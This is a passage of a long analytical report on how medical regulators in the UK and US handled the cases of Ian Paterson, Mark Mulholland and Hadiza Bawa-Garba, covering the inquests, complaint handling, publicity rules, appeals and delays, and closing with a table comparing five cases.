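Almost a third of the patients who gave evidence said that neither the trust nor Spire had recalled them, and people who had heard nothing were still coming forward in the summer of 2018. That share can't be applied to all 11,000 patients, because people the recall missed had more reason to give evidence. Some of them may not have needed an appointment. Their evidence still shows that the trust and Spire were wrong to assure the inquiry that they had seen everyone who needed an appointment.

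### The inquests

The criminal trial dealt with living patients. The coroner has to decide whether Paterson's treatment also killed people. The coroner's panel of surgeons and oncologists read the records of patients who had died to judge whether there had been a culpable failing and, if so, whether it had probably contributed more than trivially to the death. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Inquests to be held for patients of jailed breast surgeon Ian Paterson*, the early screening covered 417 deaths from breast cancer.

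That screening is a better guide than the starker death count among his mastectomy patients. The Herald reports that Debbie Douglas, a former patient, cited NHS data in which 675 of these 1,206 patients had died by 2017. Most of these women presumably had cancer, and some were old, so many would have died under any surgeon.

Inquest hearings began in autumn 2024, and the coroner, Judge Richard Foster, hoped to finish the individual cases within a year. According to 2 Hare Court (2025), the chambers of two barristers in the case, Paterson applied unsuccessfully for legal funding and an adjournment. His lawyers then accused the expert panel of bias, citing emails in which one member had called him a liar. The judge found no bias, noting that Paterson's trial had proved he told lies, but thought it best that this expert withdraw. He then paused every inquest to hear evidence on how far medical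 research supported the panel's views about what had caused the deaths.

Under the latest timetable, the inquests into the deaths of Paterson's patients will run to the end of 2027. The judge has heard 22 cases, with at least 42 to go, according to the BBC's *Jailed surgeon due for release before inquests end*. The BBC's *New inquests open into jailed surgeon's patients* puts the total at 65. Paterson is due for release in May 2027, halfway through his sentence, though the court can still compel him to give evidence. Later hearings are to examine the regulators and the patient recall.

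The cases heard so far vary a good deal:

- Gladys Currall, 82, had cancer that had already spread when Paterson removed her breast in 1998, and she died within days. The expert panel thought it "highly probable that her life was shortened by inappropriate surgery", as reported in the Jersey Evening Post's *Mastectomy on 82-year-old woman by Paterson ‘inappropriate’, inquest told*.
- Jenny Lloyd-Faux went to his clinic in 2000. He ordered no biopsy and she was told the changes were benign. The BBC's *'Probable delay led to Paterson patient's death'* reports evidence that the resulting 40-week delay in treatment contributed to her death in 2009.
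- Elaine Turbill died in 2017, after her cancer returned despite a mastectomy in 2005. Paterson told her inquest that leaving breast tissue behind would be "crazy", according to Wareham (2024), in *‘Crazy’ to leave breast tissue behind in mastectomy, disgraced surgeon tells inquest*.
- A Mrs. Gould died of natural causes after excellent care, and another surgeon had probably operated on her, according to the BBC's *Patient not operated on by Paterson, inquest finds*.

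Lloyd-Faux's case involves a missed diagnosis, not an incomplete or needless mastectomy, so a recall organized by type of operation would not have been designed to find it. Gould's case shows the opposite error, since even people screening old records carefully could attribute a patient to the wrong surgeon.

### The government's response

The inquiry made 15 recommendations. The one closest to Paterson's case, as Patient Safety Learning summarizes it, is that a hospital investigating a clinician should suspend that person over "any perceived risk to patient safety" and pass its concerns to the clinician's other employers. Such a rule would have stopped Paterson by 2007, and perhaps in 2003. It would also suspend many blameless doctors, because almost any complaint about treatment implies some risk. Requiring hospitals only to inform other employers would burden doctors less, but it would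 not have been enough to stop Paterson, since Spire knew about the ban within weeks and did little to enforce it.

The inquiry also recommended a single public record of each senior doctor's practice, covering both NHS and private work, and letters to patients that explain their treatment in plain language, according to The Coventry Observer's *Inquiry findings into rogue breast surgeon Paterson*. Private hospitals in England usually don't employ their surgeons, and one patient recalled Spire's position as "we were just renting a room to him". The organization that covered Paterson against claims used its discretion not to pay once his conduct proved criminal. The inquiry asked the government to close this liability gap urgently.

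The government plainly failed to act urgently. Ministers had promised to respond within a few months, according to UK Parliament's *Delay in the Government's Response to the Paterson Inquiry* (2020). The UK government's *Government response to the independent inquiry report* appeared in December 2021, 22 months after the inquiry reported. It came with an implementation plan, and a progress update followed two governments later.

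Bishop Graham James, who chaired the inquiry, noticed that regulators thought another case like Paterson's was unlikely, while doctors thought it entirely possible. In September 2026 an NHS trust in County Durham admitted that 20 women had undergone unnecessary mastectomies, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Trust Admits 20 Women Had Unnecessary Mastectomies After Breast Cancer Failures* (2026).

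## Mark Mulholland: repeated complaints already before the board

Between January 2022 and September 2024, four female patients of Mark Mulholland, an obstetrician and gynecologist (OB-GYN) in Richland, Washington, accused him of sexual misconduct in complaints to the Washington Medical Commission, the state's medical board. The commission therefore had the complaints in its own files, whereas Spire could say that Paterson's main employer had kept the worst information from it. The commission charged Mulholland in April 2025 and restricted his license that September, three years and eight months after the first complaint.

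Mulholland denies the allegations, and as of July 2026 the commission had not ruled on them. *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct* (Hiruko, 2026), an investigation for ProPublica and the radio station KUOW, reconstructs the case from commission and court records.

### What the commission did with each complaint

The first patient, who was pregnant, complained in January 2022 that Mulholland's cervical exam was the longest and most painful she had ever had. Mulholland replied that he tried to be as gentle as possible. The nurse in the room said the exam seemed no longer or more painful than usual. The commission closed the case by the end of July without disciplining him. The decision was reasonable on that evidence, since nobody had previously accused him of sexual misconduct to the commission.

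In October 2023, a woman who had worked at the same hospital for nine years before becoming Mulholland's patient complained that he repeatedly thrust his fingers into her during a pelvic exam and afterward complimented her on her genitals. A third patient complained that December, describing a similar movement and saying he told her he was eager to see her genitals again. His lawyer responded that Mulholland had never simply moved his fingers in and out with any patient and that he conducts his exams respectfully.

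One investigator handled both of the 2023 complaints and asked Mulholland's colleagues about him. Two had no concerns of their own, but three described problems. Alexis Tuck, an OB-GYN who worked with him until 2022, said patients kept asking to switch to her and that several told her he had mocked their weight or commented on their genitals. The investigator sent both cases up for review in February and March 2024.

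On May 31, 2024, the commission offered Mulholland an informal settlement that would have spared him a hearing and required no admission of wrongdoing. The commission blacked out much of the offer letter before releasing it, so the terms are not public. They could have been mild or severe. The Washington Medical Commission's *Spokane County Physician Enters STID for Sexual Misconduct* (2024) reports that a doctor accused of sexual misconduct with one patient settled by agreeing to take courses in ethics and boundaries and write a paper. But in 2023, according to the commission, two doctors accused of inappropriate behavior or comments by two or three patients gave up their licenses in settlements of the same kind.

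Mulholland had until June to sign, and then until August. Nothing in the released documents indicates that he did, and he went on seeing patients.

The fourth woman complained in September 2024. She said that Mulholland touched her sexually during an exam, that she had to ask him more than once to stop, and that he then encouraged her to buy sex toys. His lawyer said he did not firmly remember the appointment and discussed masturbation only with patients who had dryness or pain during sex. The lawyer added that Mulholland was sorry if any patient had misinterpreted him and would now try to have a chaperone present for the whole appointment. But a nurse or assistant had been in the room or nearby for each of the first three patients' exams, and this had done little to resolve their complaints.

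Soon after the fourth complaint, a commission lawyer sent the two 2023 cases back for more interviews. The commission filed charges covering three patients on April 29, 2025, so it left out at least one of the four women.

The commission therefore judged the first complaint alone and the next two together, and it widened the inquiry only after the fourth. By early 2024 the investigator had asked colleagues about a pattern, so the commissioners had the information they needed to consider the complaints together. The public record does not show how much weight they gave the similarities.

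### What his employer had heard

Mulholland's employer, the Kadlec clinic, had heard more about him than the commission had. Clinic records filed in a lawsuit show that Kadlec coached him in 2018 after concluding that he had probably mocked a co-worker's sexuality and religion. In a second inquiry, in 2019, a labor nurse reported that he had pinched a patient's genitals during labor, and Tuck relayed a patient's claim that he had assaulted her. Kadlec concluded in 2020 that he had "engaged in multiple instances of inappropriate behavior", put him on a behavior agreement and sent him to harassment training.

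Neither coaching nor a behavior agreement limits a doctor's privileges, so Kadlec probably had nothing it was obliged to report to the NPDB. Kadlec and its parent company, Providence, deny that they were negligent or that they knew or should have known of any abuse. When the commission's investigator asked about Mulholland, the clinic's manager wrote that he, like every other provider there, had received his "fair share of complaints".

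### How weak complaints add up

Each of the four complaints rested on a patient's word against a doctor's. Several complaints like these can be strong evidence together, even if each is too weak to prove a case alone.

Suppose that one gynecologist in 100 abuses patients, and that an abuser is 20 times as likely as an innocent doctor to draw a complaint of this kind. (Both numbers are invented.) Before any complaint, the odds that a given doctor is an abuser are 1 to 99. Each complaint multiplies the odds by 20, so after *n* complaints:

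odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 20ⁿ

One complaint raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of 17 percent. The doctor is still probably innocent, so revoking the license at that point would usually be wrong. A second complaint raises the probability to 80 percent and a third to 99 percent, although neither is stronger evidence than the first.

| Complaints | Probability of abuse, if complaints are independent | Probability of abuse, if each complaint after the first only doubles the odds |
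|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 29% |
| 3 | 99% | 45% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 62% |

The middle column assumes that innocent doctors who have already drawn one complaint are no more likely than other innocent doctors to draw another, and that the same is true among abusers. If this is wrong, later complaints count for less, as in the last column, where four complaints would not clearly meet Washington's standard of clear and convincing evidence.

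Publicity most obviously breaks the assumption, because after a news story patients think back over old appointments and lawyers look for clients. Shared sources break it too, because two people may be repeating one rumor or reporting one event. In September 2024 the commission received a second complaint about the fourth woman's case, from someone with a legal duty to report, so both complaints concerned the same appointment.

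Repeated complaints do little to rule out a doctor's manner as the explanation, because it can offend patients who have never heard of each other. A gynecologist with rough hands and a crude sense of humor might draw many complaints without having any sexual motive. Mulholland claimed roughly this when he said patients had misinterpreted him. But Washington law also forbids remarks about a patient's body or sexual history that serve no purpose in her care, so the commission could have acted on the remarks alone, whatever his motive.

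The four women's complaints otherwise look fairly independent. All of them came before the first news report, and there is no sign that the women knew one another. The accounts of patients who have sued since then are individually weaker evidence, because most of those patients came forward after the publicity. Records from before the publicity can partly make up for this, such as Kadlec's note of a June 2023 phone call in which a patient described a painful, jabbing exam.

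The number of complaints was a warning. Mulholland had received six since 2022, including the duplicate and one about rudeness, and the commission's spokeswoman said that only 11 of its licensees had as many. The commission had 41,256 licensed doctors and physician assistants and receives roughly 2,000 complaints a year. If complaints were distributed at random, the chance that any of them would receive six in three years would be less than one in 1,000. Specialty, a heavy workload or one persistent patient may explain some of the 11, but one person could read all 11 files.

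### Why the commission did not suspend him earlier

In June 2024, while Mulholland's settlement offer was open, the commission did restrict another doctor's license before a hearing. That doctor had allegedly failed to treat pregnant patients and newborns properly in 16 instances, according to the Washington Medical Commission's *License of Skagit County MD Summarily Restricted* (2024). The commission then had two open complaints and one closed complaint against Mulholland.

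The commission would also have had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, which the Washington Medical Commission's *Legal Actions and Information* gives as the standard for all cases. That is harder in gynecology, because the doctor has a legitimate reason to touch the patient. Richland police closed the third woman's report within 14 days on the grounds that the incident had happened during a medical exam.

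The commission says in its defense that few people had complained. Its spokeswoman, Stephanie Mason, told Hiruko that the charges were "what opened the door to these women coming forward". The executive director, Kyle Karinen, called the dozens of similar complaints that followed "unheard of".

Mason is probably right about the cause, but it is a better argument for charging Mulholland sooner than for waiting. The commission was short of complaints, and patients who might have complained didn't know that anyone else had. By March 2024 it had two similar accounts and statements from three colleagues who criticized him. If the commission had announced charges that spring, the other patients might have come forward a year earlier.

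Ohio's board overhauled its handling of sexual misconduct cases seven years ago. Its director, Stephanie Loucka, estimated that an emergency suspension in such a case takes between six weeks and nine months. On that timeline, Ohio would have suspended Mulholland by July 2024, nine months after the October 2023 complaint and some 14 months before Washington restricted his license. But Ohio's board might not have seen an immediate threat in the same evidence.

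### The restriction and the lawsuits

On September 17, 2025, Mulholland agreed to an interim order. The Washington Medical Commission's *Legal Actions* (2025) reports that he may not practice medicine with patients who are female at birth or identify as female, even as a consultant who never meets them. For a gynecologist, this is close to a full suspension. It is also much easier to police than Paterson's restriction, since any woman on his schedule would be a violation. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to *Case Update* (2025) by Schroeter Goldmark & Bender, a law firm that represents some of the patients.

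In December 2025 the Washington Medical Commission added six more patients to its charges against Mulholland, with allegations going back to 2017, and formally accused him of sexual misconduct for the first time. The commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) had listed a three-day hearing for that month. That hearing evidently did not take place, because by March 2026 there was no hearing date. In July 2026 the disciplinary case was still open and the restriction was in force.

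The number of patients suing grew from at least 84 in March 2026 (Hiruko) to 120 by the end of June, according to Guzman (2026) in *120 women sue over ex-Tri-Cities, WA OB-GYN sexual abuse claims*. Many are suing only Providence and the clinic. Takahama, in *WA patients sue OB-GYN alleging medical and sexual abuse*, reported that the first civil trial was due in August 2026, though the date could move. Takahama also reported in early 2026 that police were investigating and prosecutors had not charged Mulholland. Mulholland, Kadlec and Providence all deny wrongdoing in the civil cases.

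### The 1,039 doctors in the national file

Other boards have failed to act on reports of sexual misconduct. In *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians*, AbuDagga, Wolfe and colleagues (2016) searched the research version of the NPDB for reports from January 2003 to September 2013 that were coded as sexual misconduct. Of the 100,165 doctors with any report in those years, 1,039 had at least one for sexual misconduct.

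Boards had acted against 862 of the 1,039 over sexual misconduct. That sounds reassuring, but 786 of them were in the sample only because a board had acted. The useful group is the 253 doctors whom a hospital had disciplined, or for whom an insurer had paid a claim, over sexual misconduct. Boards had taken no action on that ground against 177 of these, or 70 percent. (The 177 are only 17 percent of the full 1,039.)

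The share is slightly higher for hospital discipline alone, at 95 of 131 doctors (73 percent). Oshel and Steinbrook's later test found no board action against 48 percent of doctors whom hospitals had disciplined for any reason. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later test covered 33 years and counted board action on any ground. A board in the 2016 study may have disciplined a doctor under a different label, or after the data ended. An insurer may also pay a claim without anyone establishing that the doctor committed the alleged act.

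When boards did act on sexual misconduct, they were stricter than they were with other offenses. AbuDagga and colleagues found that 89 percent of those reports included a serious action, counting probation as serious, against 68 percent of reports for other offenses. Emergency suspensions or similar summary orders were nearly three times as common, at 13.7 percent against 4.9 percent. So the main problem is probably that boards often never reach a finding, rather than that they are lenient after one.

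The study can't count doctors whose patients have complained but whom no board, hospital or insurer has reported. Mulholland was apparently one of them until September 2025. A Hawaii doctor may be another. Nine women accused him of unnecessary breast exams, and the state board had taken no action by September 2026, according to Hida (2026), *Accused Of Violating Patients, A Hawaiʻi Doctor Still Practices*.

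### Charges that patients did not hear about

A 1984 Washington law requires regulators to send press releases to local news media and the major wire services when they charge a doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards knows of no other state with such a law. The commission announced the charges against Mulholland six weeks after filing them, in an email to subscribers that didn't mention what he was accused of. The first news coverage, in June 2025, came from a tip to a local reporter.

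One woman saw him on May 1, 2025, two days after the commission filed the charges. She has since accused him in court of abusing her at that appointment. She told Hiruko that she had never heard anything bad about him and would not have gone if she had (*Washington law says to alert the public when doctors are accused of misconduct*, 2026). A prompt press release might not have reached her within two days, but it could have reached the patients he saw later that May.

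Hiruko's second investigation covered doctors who kept unrestricted licenses while charges were pending between May 2024 and July 2026. In 12 cases, the commission told the public about the charges only after the case had ended. It announced 13 others while they were still open, five of them more than two months after the charges. Four more doctors had not appeared in any announcement by July 6, 2026. Some of the 12 cases were about paperwork or a missed examination, but the delays also affected serious charges. The commission took more than nine months to announce its case against another Richland doctor, whom it accused of sexual misconduct toward five co-workers. He disputes the allegations.

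The commission maintains that it complied with the law, and two legal experts told Hiruko that an email list might conceivably be enough. Its web page on legal actions cites the quarterly newsletter as how it complies. But the issue that reported Mulholland's restriction does not list statements of charges, according to a note at the top. The emails had also become less frequent. The Washington Medical Commission's *WMC Legal Actions* (2019) promised notices of charges once a month. By 2025 the schedule was quarterly, and after June of that year subscribers received none for 11 months.

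### What Washington has changed

The commission resumed the emails on May 29, 2026, after KUOW and ProPublica had sent it questions. It sent four that day, along with a statement that it planned to make allegations against doctors more visible. Its website also has notices that briefly summarize the charges against individual doctors. One notice (Washington Medical Commission, 2026) covers a doctor charged on April 14 with withholding patient records from an investigation. It doesn't say when it went online, so it is not evidence that the commission now publicizes charges faster.

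The state's Department of Health, which handles some sexual misconduct cases itself, admitted that it had published no bulletins on 30 enforcement actions since 2016 and said it had fixed the problem. State Representative Gerry Pollet said the commission was "absolutely not complying with the law" and planned to press it for faster notices. These changes concern publicity, and the commission has not announced a new way of weighing repeated complaints or a faster process for suspension.

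Faster publicity harms doctors who turn out to have done nothing that warrants discipline. In April 2026, the Washington Medical Commission withdrew its charges against a doctor it had accused of spreading misinformation about COVID. It stated in its notice that he had never been disciplined and that his license had always been unrestricted. Mike Kreidler, one of the 1984 law's sponsors, argued that charges aren't frivolous by the time an investigation has produced them, which is usually true.

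## Hadiza Bawa-Garba: a removal that was reversed

Regulators can also be too harsh. A jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee children's doctor in Leicester, England, of manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy, and the courts refused her permission to appeal against the verdict. In January 2018, at the GMC's request, two judges struck her off the medical register. Three more senior judges reversed that order in August. The two sets of judges disagreed about whether a doctor who failed terribly on one day, but worked safely before and after it, could stay on the register.

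### Jack Adcock's last day

Jack Adcock had Down's syndrome and took enalapril for a heart condition. On February 18, 2011, after a night of illness, his family doctor sent him to Leicester Royal Infirmary, where he arrived limp and unresponsive at about 10:15 a.m. According to the Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (2018), he had pneumonia, which had already caused septic shock, a collapse of the circulation due to infection. Bawa-Garba, the most senior trainee on duty, treated him for a stomach bug and dehydration. According to evidence at her trial, his risk of death on arrival was between 4 and 20.8 percent.

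Bawa-Garba's first diagnosis was wrong, but even the prosecution's expert, Simon Nadel, considered it negligent only from the time the first blood results came back. The case against her concerned the hours that followed, which the High Court's *General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba* (2018) describes in detail.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 11 a.m. | A blood test shows high acid and very high lactate, both signs of critical illness |
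| 12:01 p.m. | An X-ray shows pneumonia, but Bawa-Garba does not look at it for three hours |
| 12:12 p.m. | A repeat blood test is incomplete but still abnormal |
| 3 p.m. | She sees the X-ray and prescribes antibiotics, which nurses give an hour later |
| About 4:15 p.m. | She obtains the morning's laboratory results, which point to infection and failing kidneys |
| 4:30 p.m. | She tells the senior doctor about the pneumonia and one abnormal result, but says Jack is much better |
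| 6:30 p.m. | She speaks to the senior doctor again and raises no concerns |
| 7:45 p.m. | Jack's heart fails; he dies at 9:20 |

Jack also received a dose of enalapril on the ward, which may have contributed to his death but did not cause it. During the resuscitation, Bawa-Garba briefly mistook him for a child whom doctors had decided not to revive. Both sides at the trial agreed that this made no difference to the outcome.

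### The conditions on the ward

Bawa-Garba had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute unit since. She was covering the assessment unit, the emergency department and the ward, and worked 12 or 13 hours without a break. A computer failure delayed the laboratory results and left her without a more junior doctor's help. A temporary nurse, Isabel Amaro, switched off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling her and did not mention his high temperature. The hospital's own investigation found many failures, including staff shortages and no automatic review by a senior doctor.

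These conditions explain some of the errors better than others. Between noon and 3 p.m. she was busy with other children, and nobody told her the X-ray was ready. But the computer failure can't explain why she told the senior doctor that Jack was much better, since she had the laboratory results by then.

Prosecutors told her in April 2012 that they would not charge her, then changed their minds after the inquest. She kept working at the hospital until November 2015, when a jury in Nottingham convicted her and Amaro of manslaughter by gross negligence. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict only if her conduct was "truly exceptionally bad". He gave both women suspended two-year prison sentences.

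### Suspension or erasure

In June 2017 a tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year. It found that she had corrected the faults in her practice, had worked safely for almost four years after Jack's death, and was no more likely to fail suddenly than any other competent doctor. It suspended her only to maintain public confidence and professional standards. The GMC had asked for erasure, but the tribunal thought that disproportionate and cited an earlier ruling that regulators should not "sacrifice the career of an otherwise competent and useful doctor" to satisfy a demand for blame.

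The GMC appealed, using a power it had held only since the end of 2015. It explains in *Our appeal of the original sanction* that it thought the tribunal had unlawfully revisited the jury's verdict. The High Court agreed. Mr. Justice Ouseley reasoned that the jury had heard about most of the hospital's failings and had still found Bawa-Garba's conduct exceptionally bad, so the tribunal could not use them to reduce her blame below that level. The GMC's guidance suggests erasure for serious harm caused by incompetence, even without a continuing risk. Ouseley thought suspension could maintain public confidence only with stronger mitigation than hers.

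The Court of Appeal rejected this argument for several reasons:

- The hospital's failings were only marginal at the trial. Both sides had agreed to keep the hospital's investigation report from the jury, and the judge had told jurors to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault.
- The jury had to judge her past conduct, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in the future.
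- Some cases of gross negligence are much worse than others, and the trial judge had passed a "conspicuously light sentence".
- Mr. Justice Ouseley had said there was no presumption that a manslaughter conviction leads to erasure, but had in effect applied one.

The appeal judges had the better argument about the verdict, because a jury decides whether conduct passes a threshold, not how far past it the conduct went. They held only that a reasonable tribunal could choose suspension and that the High Court should have respected that choice. They restored the suspension and sent it back to the tribunal service for review.

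Mr. Justice Ouseley also thought the tribunal had made too little of the fact that nobody had clearly explained why a well-trained doctor had failed so badly. This point is harder to answer, because four safe years are weaker evidence than they sound. A doctor who failed that badly at random, once every ten years on average, would have about a two in three chance of going four years without doing so. But nothing suggested that her risk was that high, and two senior colleagues described her as an excellent doctor.

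### The family and the profession

The tribunal recorded that Jack's death still caused his family great distress. It also held the lack of evidence of an apology against Bawa-Garba, although she had expressed condolences. Her lawyer later told the High Court that she had apologized.

Bereaved relatives also spoke to Sir Norman Williams, who led the review *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2018). One agreed with the GMC's decision to appeal in a particular case. Two families felt that regulators had sidelined them, and one relative had waited more than seven years for the criminal and regulatory proceedings to end. The review does not name them, though that wait matches the time since Jack's death.

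Doctors mostly saw the case differently. Many thought they could have made the same mistakes on such a shift, and some described a "toxic fear", according to the GMC's *Independent review of gross negligence manslaughter and culpable homicide* (2019), which Leslie Hamilton chaired. Taylor and Reynolds's *Tragedy heaped upon tragedy* reports a historic vote of no confidence in the GMC. The Health Secretary publicly expressed concern the morning after the High Court ruling, according to the barristers' chambers 7BR (2018).

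The public was closer to the GMC's position than to the doctors'. In a survey for the Hamilton review, 62 percent of respondents in England, Wales and Northern Ireland would have struck off a doctor convicted of manslaughter after a series of errors in a hospital with wider problems. But opinions depended heavily on the outcome. The share who wanted a doctor suspended or struck off for the same single error rose from 19 to 67 percent when respondents learned that the patient had died.

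The researchers also found little sign that individual cases damage trust in doctors in general. Only three participants remembered Bawa-Garba's case after prompting, and none remembered her name. This weakens the argument that public confidence depended on erasing her from the medical register, though it isn't an answer to a family who believe that a doctor responsible for a child's death should not practice.

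### The GMC's right to appeal

The Williams review recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions, and the Hamilton review agreed. The GMC had used the power selectively. From the end of 2015 to April 2018, tribunals imposed a lighter sanction than it wanted in 197 cases, and it appealed 25 of them. It won 15 of the 17 appeals that the courts had decided after a hearing.

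Williams's panel thought removing the GMC's power to appeal would do the public little harm, because the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, can bring the same appeals. The authority would not have brought nine of the GMC's 25 appeals. Those nine had led to only two harsher sanctions, one of which was under appeal, presumably Bawa-Garba's. If so, only one remained after she won. The panel's stronger reason was that the power had made doctors distrust the GMC and made them less willing to learn openly from mistakes.

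The government accepted the recommendation in June 2018 but still hasn't carried it out. In January 2026 the GMC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that the GMC would lose its power to appeal tribunal decisions that year (Tanner, 2026, *GMC to lose power to appeal MPTS decisions this year*). The government then proposed to keep the power and extend it to interim decisions (Clinical Services Journal, *Coalition formed to oppose GMC’s right of appeal*). After the doctors' union began legal action, ministers agreed in July to consult again, which BMA (2026) called a climbdown. The new consultation opened on December 3 (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework*).

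### What doctors stopped writing down

British doctors are expected to write reflections on their work, including their mistakes, so that they and their supervisors can learn from them. After the case, many doctors feared that prosecutors or the GMC would use these notes against them. Bawa-Garba's legal defense organization told Williams's panel that this had not happened to her. Neither the judge nor the jury saw the reflective statement in her training portfolio. She herself shared some reflections at the tribunal to show how she had improved her practice.

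The fear rested partly on a mistake about her case, but it had some basis. Prosecutors told the panel that they could use reflective notes but were unlikely to. Since 2015 the GMC could also demand information from doctors under investigation. Nobody suggested that it had ever demanded reflections, and it promised never to do so, but one doctor told the Hamilton review that "GMC assurances aren't believable".

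The two reviews proposed different remedies. Williams wanted to bar the GMC from demanding reflections but let the courts keep access to them, because no other profession has such an exemption and granting one would seem to put health workers above the law. Hamilton asked Parliament and the devolved governments to consider legal protection for reflections, as the only way to make doctors completely open.

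Hamilton was right that a promise from the GMC can't reassure doctors about prosecutors. But if a surgeon like Paterson had written down what he knew, full protection could have hidden the best evidence against him. A 2017 draft bill on safety investigations offered a compromise. It would have kept what investigators learned confidential, with exceptions for crime, misconduct and continuing danger. The High Court could also have ordered disclosure after weighing the harm to future investigations.

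No one knows how much the case reduced doctors' candor. Both reviews received reports that some doctors had stopped writing reflections, but neither measured how many, and frightened or angry doctors were probably more likely to give evidence. Doctors who stopped writing reflections may also have kept reporting errors. Still, even a modest loss of candor would matter to regulators, because they learned about Duntsch mainly from colleagues who chose to speak up.

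Bawa-Garba's case shows that doctors can have conflicting incentives about admitting fault. She did not testify before the tribunal, which therefore could not conclude that she had complete insight into her failings. The GMC compared her unfavorably with doctors who report themselves and accept responsibility. But for much of the time since Jack's death, she had been under threat of prosecution, and admitting fault then might have helped to convict her.

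### The cost of being investigated

Doctors' fear of prosecution was out of proportion to the risk. The Williams review counted 37 doctors prosecuted for gross negligence manslaughter since 1994, or about one or two a year, in a country with roughly 250,000 licensed doctors. Police investigations are much more common. The Hamilton review cites research that found only 6 percent of them lead to a prosecution.

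The GMC's own investigations affect far more people. According to 2016 figures, about 6,000 a year ended in no action, partly because the law requires the GMC to investigate any allegation about a doctor's fitness to practice. Most of these doctors had presumably done nothing that warranted discipline, though some may have deserved a closer look. One doctor told the Hamilton review that the proceedings had endangered their mental health for about six months. Another heard from the GMC only at the beginning and end of a year-long investigation. The support service funded by the GMC reached about 100 doctors a year.

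Ethnic minority doctors are more likely than others to be referred to the GMC. Williams's panel found no evidence that the GMC's procedures discriminate, so the difference seems to arise earlier, when employers and others decide whom to report.

These accounts show that an investigation can seriously harm a doctor who has done nothing wrong. They can't show how often this happens, because the doctors chose to write to the review and there was no comparison group. A doctor under investigation may also be distressed about the patient's death, or may have been ill already.

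### Slow procedures or fair ones

Haste did not cause the mistake in Bawa-Garba's case. The High Court ordered her erasure almost seven years after Jack died.

| Step | Time since Jack's death |
|---|---|
| Prosecutors decide not to charge her | 1 year 2 months |
| Prosecutors reverse that decision | 3 years 10 months |
| Jury convicts her | 4 years 9 months |
| Tribunal suspends her | 6 years 4 months |
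| High Court orders erasure | 6 years 11 months |
| Court of Appeal restores the suspension | 7 years 6 months |

The delay did help her in one way, by giving her time to show that she could practice safely. The tribunal also relied on evidence from her supervision by a senior doctor, Jonathan Cusack, who at first met her every two weeks. A regulator could get the same kind of evidence by promptly putting a doctor under supervision.

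Acting early can also lead to errors. The GMC obtained an interim order against Bawa-Garba while her case was pending, and the High Court discharged it after a few months. *High Court overturns GMC interim restrictions on doctor over private relationship allegations* (Fitness to Practise News, 2026) describes another case, in which the court overturned interim conditions on a doctor, finding that the tribunal had not established a sufficient basis for them. Such cases are a reason to require good evidence for an interim order and to let a court review it quickly, but not to wait years before seeking one.

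A fair process takes time, because a doctor must be able to answer the allegations and the GMC may have to wait while the police investigate. This can justify months of delay, and sometimes more when there is a criminal trial. But many of the doctors who wrote to the Hamilton review complained that their cases took too long, and the review recommended that the GMC shorten them. One way to do this is to ask an independent expert about a case before opening a full investigation. When the GMC tried this, 67 percent of the cases went no further, which spared those doctors a longer process and left investigators more time for the other cases.

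## What the five cases share, and why regulators are slow

The table compares the five cases. The first-restriction column includes only the regulator's own orders, because hospitals often acted earlier. Bawa-Garba's row departs from the headings and lists the main steps in her case, where the dispute was about how harsh the decision should be.

| Doctor | First warning to anyone | First notice to the regulator | Regulator's first restriction | License removed | Known harm between notice and restriction |
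|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duntsch | Drug complaint during his training; surgical warning in December 2011 | Summer 2012 | June 2013 | December 2013 | At least 15 patients injured, by the prosecutors' count |
| Shipman | Drug offenses, by 1976; suspicion of murder in March 1998 | 1976, about his addiction only | None before his arrest in September 1998 | 2000 | 214 killings after 1976, but the GMC had no notice of them |
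| Paterson | 1996, after a harmful operation; breast surgery concerns in 2003 | By December 2010 | July 2011 | 2017 | No published count; he operated until June 2011 |
| Mulholland | By 2019, at his clinic | January 2022 | September 2025 | Case still open in July 2026 | None proved; three more patients had complained by September 2024 |
| Bawa-Garba | Patient dies, February 2011 | Jury convicts her, November 2015 | Tribunal suspends her, June 2017 | High Court orders erasure, January 2018; Court of Appeal restores the suspension, August 2018 | None known |

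### Where the time went

A dangerous doctor can keep working because nobody warns the regulator, because the regulator is slow to decide, or because nobody enforces its order.

Missing warnings explain Shipman's case almost entirely, because the GMC did not know about the murders. They also explain most of Paterson's case. Colleagues raised concerns about his breast surgery in 2003, but no complaint reached the GMC for about seven years. The GMC restricted him about seven months after that. For the last three of those seven years, he worked under an order from his employer that nobody enforced.

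Slow decisions did more damage in the two American cases. Duntsch operated on about 24 new patients after his friend Jerry Summers woke up paralyzed, but only two to four of them before the Texas board received a complaint. Baylor still lengthened the board's inquiry by staying silent, because it had the best evidence. Washington's commission restricted Mulholland 44 months after the first complaint and 23 months after the second. The 23 months is the fairer measure of the delay, because the first complaint was weak on its own.

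Bawa-Garba's case was also slow, mainly because prosecutors took almost four years to decide to charge her. But a faster process would not have resolved the disagreement about whether she should lose her license.

Five notorious cases can't show how common each kind of delay is, because a board that suspends a surgeon promptly after a second complaint rarely makes the news. McIntosh and colleagues cite a study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors, which has the same weakness but is still useful. In that study, 97 percent of the cases involved repeated, intentional acts, and in at least 20 percent somebody had ignored a report.

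In another case, the board received a warning and decided fairly quickly, but wrongly. In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's board that the cancer specialist Farid Fata was giving patients drugs they didn't need. A year later she received a letter saying the state had found no wrongdoing. Fata went on giving chemotherapy to people without cancer until 2013, when his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities shut down his practice. A faster decision would have helped his patients only if the board had also investigated better.

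### Money and staff in Georgia

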